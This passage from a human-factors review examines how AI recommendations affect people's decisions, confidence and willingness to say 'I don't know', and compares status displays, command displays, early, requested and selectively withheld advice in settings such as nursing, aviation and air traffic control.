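Lee measured confidence in a skill, which is different from confidence in a decision. An operator may know they are good at running pumps by hand but still be unsure about one setting. The experiments show that self-confidence helps predict when people hand over control, but they do not show that the controllers made anyone less confident. Someone who was unsure from the start may readily follow a system that did not cause their doubt.

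### How often do people give up a right answer?

In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Before seeing any advice, they gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. They read on the screen that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, and they earned money for each correct answer.

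Students' initial answers differed from the AI's in 206 cases. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when their initial confidence was at the lowest level, and still did so 35.9 percent of the time when it was at the highest. The least confident students were probably close to guessing, so they had little reason to keep their own answers.

Cohen and colleagues do not report harmful and helpful switches separately, but their figures allow an estimate. Their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 disagreements and wrong in 98. The students' first answers were right in 37 percent of these disagreements, or about 76. All of those were cases in which the AI was wrong, because two different answers to a puzzle cannot both be right. After seeing the AI's answer, students were right in only 33 of the 98 cases, so they had given up at least 43 correct answers.

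| Before the switch | Cases | Switches | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right, AI wrong | About 76 | At least 43 harmful | 57% |
| Student wrong, AI right | 108 | 70 helpful | 65% |

The estimate assumes that the average accuracy figures refer to these same 206 disagreements. The numbers above imply that students were right in 50 percent of cases after seeing the AI's answer, which supports this assumption because the reported average is 49.8 percent.

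Advice therefore raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, even though students gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. They gained because the AI was right more often than they were when the two disagreed. There is little sign that they could tell when it was right. If they had always adopted its answer, they would have been right in 52 percent of these cases, about the same as when they chose between the two answers themselves. With only 27 students, both switching rates are rough estimates, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

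Participants in a larger experiment were similarly willing to switch. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken recommendation, then chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half confirmed the participant's first choice and half contradicted it.

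Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2 percent when it confirmed them. The low rate after confirmation suggests that the contradiction caused nearly all of the switches. Decisions also took longer after a contradiction, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7.

The researchers did not treat any diagnosis as correct, so these switches cannot be counted as harmful or helpful. Not all of them show doubt or deference, either. Each recommendation came with a short explanation linking the diagnosis to the symptoms, and a participant may have switched because the explanation mentioned something they had missed.

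### Does confidence fall?

When the recommendation contradicted them, participants in the diagnosis experiment became only slightly less confident on average, by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that confidence fell by 0.36 points in the 176 cases where participants kept their diagnosis. But in the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

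The 0.36-point fall in confidence is the clearest direct measurement of self-doubt in any of these experiments, and it is small. Perhaps it should have been larger, since disagreement is a good reason to be less sure. The people who switched must also have lost some confidence in their first diagnosis, unless they were deferring to the advice, but they rated only their new diagnosis, so that loss wasn't measured.

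A confirming recommendation had a much larger effect, raising confidence by 0.96 points. The script confirmed whatever the participant had chosen, so the confirmation was no evidence that they were right. False reassurance may therefore be a greater risk than self-doubt in tasks like this one, because a person who is wrong and receives confirmation has less reason to check.

Students' confidence barely changed in the puzzle experiment either, averaging 3.66 before they saw the AI's answer and 3.61 afterwards, although their accuracy rose considerably. The explanations then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy.

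Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, concluded that seeing advice made people more confident in themselves. They asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a work retreat, and to rate their confidence in planning each event before and after the task. For two of the events, about half of the participants, chosen at random, also received a plan written by GPT-4.

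Overall, people with and without advice did not differ in their final self-confidence, but initial confidence predicted final confidence less strongly in the group that received advice. Compared with similar people who had no advice, those who started out less confident than average ended up slightly more confident, and those who started out more confident than average ended up slightly less so. For someone whose initial confidence was one standard deviation above average, the reduction was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

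Advice therefore narrowed the range of confidence at least as much as it raised confidence. The effect was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and it did not last. For a final event without advice, both groups rated their confidence slightly lower than at the start of the experiment, by a similar amount.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 200 people, suggested the opposite. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's plan, and self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. This result is hard to interpret because people who turn down help may differ from those who accept it. Those who declined may also have gained confidence from finishing the plan on their own.

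People's confidence may also drift toward the level the AI expresses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this by asking 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80 percent of the time and, on average, 80 percent confident. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction before seeing the AI's answer.

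During the second stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the third stage, when the AI was no longer there, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start. The drift was weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and their confidence in the third stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised the participant, had an equal say or made the decision itself.

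Drift of this kind could produce self-doubt in people who begin with more confidence than the AI expresses, but it should make less confident people surer of themselves. The participants were right only 64 percent of the time without help, so most of them would have had no good reason to become 80 percent sure. Every group worked with the AI in the second stage, so the study cannot rule out that practice alone caused some of the change in confidence.

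Overconfidence also seems to be more common than self-doubt in related research. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of work on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues with 246 and 452 people. In the first, a language model improved people's scores on logic questions by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

The evidence that advice changes decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes a general loss of confidence. Some self-doubt certainly occurs among people who keep their answers after a disagreement. How much occurs among people who switch is unknown, because none of these experiments asked them to rate the answer they had given up.

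### Answers that people never work out

Advice can also stop people from coming up with the right answer themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that its advice would almost always be wrong.

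In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, compared with 6 and 3 percent for those who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows the first two of these three experiments, which the researchers call their second and third studies.

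| Experiment | Stakes | "I don't know", without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study | None | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
| Second study | Money | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| Third study | None | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| Third study | Money | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |

Access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers whether or not money was at stake, but the reduction was smaller when it was. Participants who could lose money asked the AI for help less often, which probably explains part of the difference. They still asked about more than four of the six questions on average.

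Some of the participants with AI would presumably have answered correctly without it, since the groups without AI were correct more often. They may have remembered the right detail and dropped it when the AI disagreed, or they may have read the AI's answer before trying to remember. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record a first answer, so their results do not show how often each happened. Self-doubt does not look like the main cause, because confidence was much higher with AI. In the second study's condition without stakes, average confidence on the researchers' scale was about 30 for participants without AI and 76 for those with it.

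In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, which is closer to a control room or cockpit, where operators may receive recommendations they didn't ask for. The result was much the same. Without stakes, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

The experiments show that when an answer is available, even a wrong one, people can lose the habit of admitting that they don't know. For an operator, admitting it might mean asking a colleague or taking another reading. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, and several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the results don't show how much harm an ordinary AI would do.

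The event-planning experiment is a milder example. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who received these plans included 18 percent of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25 percent for people who planned without advice. People who began with a finished plan were less likely to think of the steps it lacked. They did not have to doubt or reject those steps, because the AI plans contained no arguments against them.

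### Would trained operators do the same?

Most participants in the recent experiments were doing unfamiliar tasks and were often wrong without help, so they had good reason to change their answers. Trained operators are usually right more often and probably start out more confident, and in the puzzle experiment more confident people switched less. The switching rates from puzzles and symptom descriptions therefore probably overstate how often trained operators would change their answers on familiar problems.

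Training does not prevent people from following wrong advice, as Manzey's trained students showed. Skitka reports that pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error in a parallel NASA study. In other simulator research, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but assigning pilots to conditions that demanded more accountability made no significant difference.

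People are an estimated 30 to 60 percent more likely to make an error when an AI gives them wrong advice than when they have no advice, according to a chapter on decision bias in the National Academies report on human-AI teams. The chapter covers older research with image analysts, pilots and air traffic controllers. In a 2005 study it cites, air traffic controllers performed better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

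The committee attributes these errors to anchoring. People start from the recommendation and look for information that supports or contradicts it, instead of reaching their own conclusion and comparing it with the recommendation. An operator who works this way has no independent decision to doubt. The chapter adds that decision quality can depend on whether the person or the system goes first. Experiments in which people answer before seeing the advice may therefore produce more self-doubt than ordinary work does.

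Time pressure could strengthen or weaken the influence of wrong advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10. They also cite research on pathologists in which an AI that agreed with a wrong estimate was less likely to reinforce it under time pressure. People take longer to decide when advice contradicts them, which suggests that reconsidering takes time. Operators in a hurry are so probably more likely to follow or ignore a recommendation outright than to have second thoughts about their own choice.

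Self-doubt is most likely when an operator already has a plan and a conflicting recommendation appears, as in the box task. None of these experiments measured confidence in that situation. Researchers could measure it by adapting the method they already use to test situation awareness. They would freeze the simulation just before a recommendation appears and ask the operator which box they are about to choose and how sure they are. After the operator has read the recommendation, they would ask again how sure the operator is about that box. Each freeze gives the operator extra time to think, so the researchers would also need trials without freezes to check that operators follow the recommendations about as often when the boxes keep moving.

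## Which forms of guidance cost the operator less?

Designers can reduce the chance that a recommendation will contradict a plan the operator has already made. The computer can describe the situation without recommending anything, give its recommendation before the operator has a plan, wait until the operator asks, or stay silent in some cases. Most of these remedies have a drawback, usually lost time or extra errors when the computer is wrong.

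### Describing the situation or advising on it

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide how to respond to them, as in air defence. Some participants saw the computer's identification of the aircraft (status information), some saw a recommended response, and some saw both. The two kinds of help were about equally useful when the computer was right. When it was wrong, performance dropped more among participants who had seen a recommendation than among those who had seen only the identification.

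Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, obtained a similar result with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, and nine had a command display, which told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

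That conclusion follows if both displays help equally when they are accurate, because the status display does less harm when it is inaccurate. It may not follow if commands also save time. A pilot can act on a command at once, but has to work out how to respond to a description of the ice.

The advantage of status information also seems to depend on how often the computer is wrong. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people decided which military units should engage which targets. One form of help organised the information, and three others recommended decisions. People decided faster when the help was reliable. When it was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with the three kinds of recommendation than with the organised information. When it was right only 60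 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with both.

Operators may be more likely to lose confidence in themselves when they work with a very good automated system than with a poor one. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, and their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Yet they felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. This was confidence in a skill, however, rather than in a particular decision.

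More recent evidence is less favourable to status information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the two kinds of help separately in an experiment with 142 students. In each of 120 missions, students had up to a minute to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as traffic, changed these figures. The computer recommended a vehicle in half the missions. About two-thirds of the students also saw graphs of the computer's scores for each vehicle, and some of these scores were wrong.

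Students chose faster and more accurately with recommendations. The status graphs also made them faster and reduced their workload, but improved accuracy significantly only when shown with a recommendation.

The recommendations made students who had seen graphs worse at judging, after each choice, whether the computer's information had been accurate. Gegoff and colleagues infer that students examined the graphs more closely when they had to choose unaided. Someone who checks less will do well while a system is reliable but may be slow to notice when it isn't. The overall gain in accuracy is an average over right and wrong recommendations, so it is compatible with Sarter and Schroeder's finding that wrong commands do more harm than wrong descriptions.

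### Predictions and annotations in nursing

Morey, Rayo and Woods ran a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

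AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with the difference, without AI, between their concern for emergency patients and for other patients. If they normally rated emergency patients three points higher, a 100 percent decline would mean that a misleading prediction moved their rating three points in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look routine.

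Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction "swept everything else away". It appeared as a solid red bar, so its prominence may explain some of its influence. The prediction didn't tell nurses what to do, so it was not strictly a recommendation, but they had to give a number for how worried they were, and the percentage on the screen came close to supplying one.

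A hospital that chose annotations over predictions would therefore give up some of the benefit of accurate AI to avoid some of the harm of misleading AI. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI misleads. If every prediction were either the best kind or the worst, and gains and losses of equal size mattered equally, predictions would help on balance unless more than about a third were misleading. But missing an emergency usually matters much more than responding faster to a patient the nurse was already worried about, so the acceptable share of misleading predictions would be far lower.

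The nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, although many of the cases that were difficult for the AI were easy for nurses working without it. The researchers think this happened because the AI changed how nurses assessed the patients, rather than because nurses made too little effort or consciously left the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to try harder or to remember that the AI can be wrong is unlikely to help much.

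### Before or after the operator decides

Early advice saves the operator the most thinking, which is both helpful and risky. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also ask the computer for a route that met conditions they set. The third suggested a route as soon as the computer detected a problem.

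Pilots thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow which routes they considered. Those who received an early suggestion tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a poor route the computer suggested. They had little chance to doubt a plan of their own because the suggestion arrived before they had made one. Pilots who sketched their own routes avoided this problem but had to do more of the planning themselves.

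A system can prevent this by asking for the operator's answer before it shows its own. The operator then has to examine the evidence independently, and a disagreement becomes a useful warning. But giving a first answer also makes self-doubt possible, and people don't necessarily defend their answer. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who had first given the right answer abandoned it in more than half of their disagreements with the AI. Both this experiment and the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked every participant for a first answer, so neither can show how many errors the procedure prevents.

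The added time is easier to estimate. Asking the operator for a first answer makes all advice as slow as the slow advice in the earlier example, which added 2.3 seconds to a 6-second decision and led a busy operator to make fewer correct decisions than with no advice.

The computer could take up less of the operator's time by showing its answer only when it differs from the operator's. If the answers differ in 26 of 100 decisions, as they do for the 80 percent operator and the 90 percent system, the average decision would take about 6.6 seconds, which is roughly the break-even point in that example. The true figure would probably be higher, because people take longer to respond to a contradiction than to a confirmation. Operators would also have to enter their answer before the computer could compare it with its own, and every message would mean that they might be wrong.

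### On request or automatically

A recommendation that appears only on request takes no reading time from operators who don't want it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) studied when people choose to rely on a recommendation. Students judged whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. The typical student was right about 95 percent of the time on easy patterns and about 52 percent on hard ones. In the version where recommendations appeared only on request, students who asked for one had to wait a second for it, while the dots stopped moving.

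With equal numbers of easy and hard patterns, such a student would be right about 74 percent of the time working alone and 70 percent of the time always following the algorithm. A student who followed it only on the hard patterns would be right about 83 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues found that students were very selective about when they relied on the algorithm. Learning how its accuracy compared with their own mattered most, and this is harder in jobs where operators rarely find out whether they were right.

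*Is it auto or manual?* describes two further experiments with moving dots and similar levels of difficulty. In the first, people could ask for a recommendation, and they asked more often on easy patterns when the algorithm was right 80 percent of the time instead of 70. This help was mostly wasted, because they were already right about 95 percent of the time on those patterns. If errors are independent, someone that accurate will be right in about 83 percent of the cases where they and the 80 percent algorithm disagree, so they should keep their own answer.

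In the second experiment, the recommendation loaded automatically after either 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter delay, people more often examined the recommendation and then disagreed with it. A longer delay may discourage people from waiting for advice they don't need, since they can answer before it arrives, but it also slows down those who do need it. Response times suggested that people used the advice in at least two ways. Some agreed with it quickly, as a guess that was better than chance, while others made an effort to combine it with what they saw.

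Neither pair of results isolates the difference between requested and automatic advice. Liang and colleagues used automatic recommendations in their first experiments and let operators request them in the later ones, but they also changed the training and feedback. *Is it auto or manual?* also tested requested and automatic recommendations in separate experiments.

Unsolicited advice may also irritate people into rejecting it. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, found that consumers sometimes respond to unsolicited recommendations by choosing the opposite. It is uncertain whether trained operators do the same, since they have more at stake than shoppers and more reason to know how good the advice is.

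A more serious weakness of requests is that operators cannot ask about a problem they haven't noticed, such as two converging aircraft that a controller has overlooked. People may also ask too readily once help is available, as they did in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where most of the advice was wrong. Requests therefore suit choices the operator knows are difficult, but they are a poor substitute for an alarm.

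### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

A system can also control when it gives advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI that withholds some of its advice. They analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as those about credit cards and retirement plans. Each question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option and rated their confidence in it, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

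One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth, they saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch from the option they had picked to another good one. The table shows how often participants switched and how mentally demanding they later rated the experience. The experts are the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest.

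| Participants | Advice in the earlier decisions | Switched to the recommended option | Mental burden (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Always | 38.2% | 2.64 |
| Self-rated experts | Sometimes withheld | 53.3% | 2.14 |
| Everyone else | Always | 73.4% | 2.81 |
| Everyone else | Sometimes withheld | 68.1% | 2.81 |

Self-rated experts found the selective AI less demanding and were more willing to follow its later advice. The other participants seemed slightly less willing, although that drop was not statistically significant by itself. The pattern depended on how expert people felt, and it disappeared when Wolczynski and colleagues instead divided participants by how accurate their first answers were.

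Participants who had already picked a good option gained nothing by switching to the other one, so more switching is not always an improvement. A more useful measure is how often experts accepted the AI's correction when their first answer was wrong. Experts who always received advice did so 57 percent of the time in the early decisions but only 41 percent later. Those who received selective advice did so 61 percent of the time before the AI first withheld advice and 67 percent afterwards. Selective advice seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to listen, and an exploratory analysis suggests that it also made their final answers more accurate.

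Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the burden of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. In their analysis, however, lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose. Participants also rated the burden only at the end, so those who had rejected the advice for other reasons may have remembered it as more tiresome.

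Needless contradiction is another possible cause. In cases where one group saw no advice, the other group received a recommendation that contradicted their choice, even if that choice was just as good. Experts may have tired of these contradictions rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements an expert had faced and their later acceptance of advice, but they had too few experts to rule one out.

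Selective advice did not detectably change experts' confidence in their first answers to the last two questions, so constant advice, with its extra contradictions, does not appear to have reduced their general confidence. Participants rated the AI's recommendation after reading it but did not rate their own first answer again, so the experiment cannot show whether they came to doubt that answer.

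The researchers withheld advice at random because they wanted to study reactions to silence rather than improvements in the advice. A working system needs a rule for when to withhold advice, and the choice of rule makes a large difference to accuracy. The operator in the earlier example is right in 98 percent of easy cases and 62 percent of hard ones, and the system is right in 90 percent of both. If the system advises only on hard cases, the operator can reach the same 94 percent accuracy as before with half as many recommendations to read. If it advises only on easy cases and the operator follows it, the operator will be right 76 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent without the system.

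Many proposed systems withhold advice when their confidence in it is low. That rule can fail because cases that are hard for the system may be even harder for the operator. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work on a better rule, withholding advice that is unlikely to improve on the operator's own decision. Applying this rule requires a record of the operator's earlier decisions, which the system uses to estimate how well they would do alone.

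Operators may also take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Students in Skitka's study missed far more events when they had an aid that failed to announce them than when they had no aid. A message that no advice is available reduces this risk, but the operator then has to read it. It also helps only when the system can detect that it is withholding something, which it can't do when it has missed a fault.

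### Alternatives, confidence and reasons

A list of several options is less likely than a single recommendation to contradict the operator's plan, but it takes longer to read. There is little evidence about which is better. In the box task, operators addressed about as many targets when they picked from the computer's options as when the computer picked for them. In the coding experiment with 65 students, the assistant that showed more suggestions at once was less popular, but it also offered suggestions more often.

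A second option is most useful when the operator and the system are often both wrong. In the earlier example with five possible answers, neither was right in 23 percent of their disagreements. The system's second choice might correct some of those cases, but only if the operator recognises it as better than the other two answers. The operator would also have to read it every time it didn't help.

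Telling operators how accurate a system is takes almost none of their time, but they may not act on it. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. Participants had a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time, and some read that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants still deviated from the rule and scored lower than if they had followed it. They deviated more when they received feedback on their answers.

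A confidence level for each recommendation should be more useful than an overall accuracy rate, since it can show the operator which recommendations to question. Participants in the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues used it well, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants seem to have ignored it. People's own confidence can also shift toward the stated level, which helps only if that level is accurate.

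Reasons take the longest to read, but they don't always slow people down. The graphs in the vehicle experiment saved time, probably because they showed results that students would otherwise have had to calculate in their heads. The graphs also let students check a recommendation against the map to see whether the computer had missed something on the route.

Explanations that justify an answer but don't reduce the operator's work have helped less. In the puzzle experiment, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate, and the nurses' annotations did not protect them from misleading predictions. Gegoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who saw more of a system's reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and sometimes worse. A detailed explanation can make a wrong recommendation look well founded. An operator who needs to catch errors would probably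 benefit more from seeing the readings behind the recommendation, in a form that is quick to check.

### Urgent and unhurried decisions

When decisions take a few seconds and others are waiting, advice should arrive before the operator has worked out an answer, and a single clear recommendation is the quickest to read. But operators in a hurry will often follow a recommendation without checking it, so this form suits systems that are rarely wrong about the kind of case at hand. Where errors are more common or the situation is unfamiliar, the results with pilots favour status information. This information should be brief, since the timeline on the simulated frigate took up students' attention even though they seldom looked at it. It is probably best to give no advice on choices that operators already make quickly and well.

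An operator with minutes to spare can record a decision, then see the recommendation and check the figures behind it. They may lose some confidence if the recommendation differs from their decision, but that is often reasonable, and they have time to take another reading or ask a colleague. Advice on request also suits this work, provided that warnings about problems the operator may have missed still appear automatically. Experienced operators may stay more willing to listen if the system leaves out recommendations that would not improve their decisions. Less confident operators may prefer advice every time. Nobody has yet tested whether the financial results hold for professionals.

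These suggestions combine results from separate experiments. None of the experiments that varied the form of guidance measured both the time the guidance took from an ongoing task and operators' confidence in a decision they had already made. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman timed decisions, tracked a second task and asked people how self-confident they felt, but did not ask for confidence in each decision before and after the advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked for those ratings and timed the decisions, but their participants had no other task. A designer adding a recommendation to a busy control room can therefore estimate how many seconds it will take to read, but has little basis for predicting how often it will make operators doubt a sound decision.
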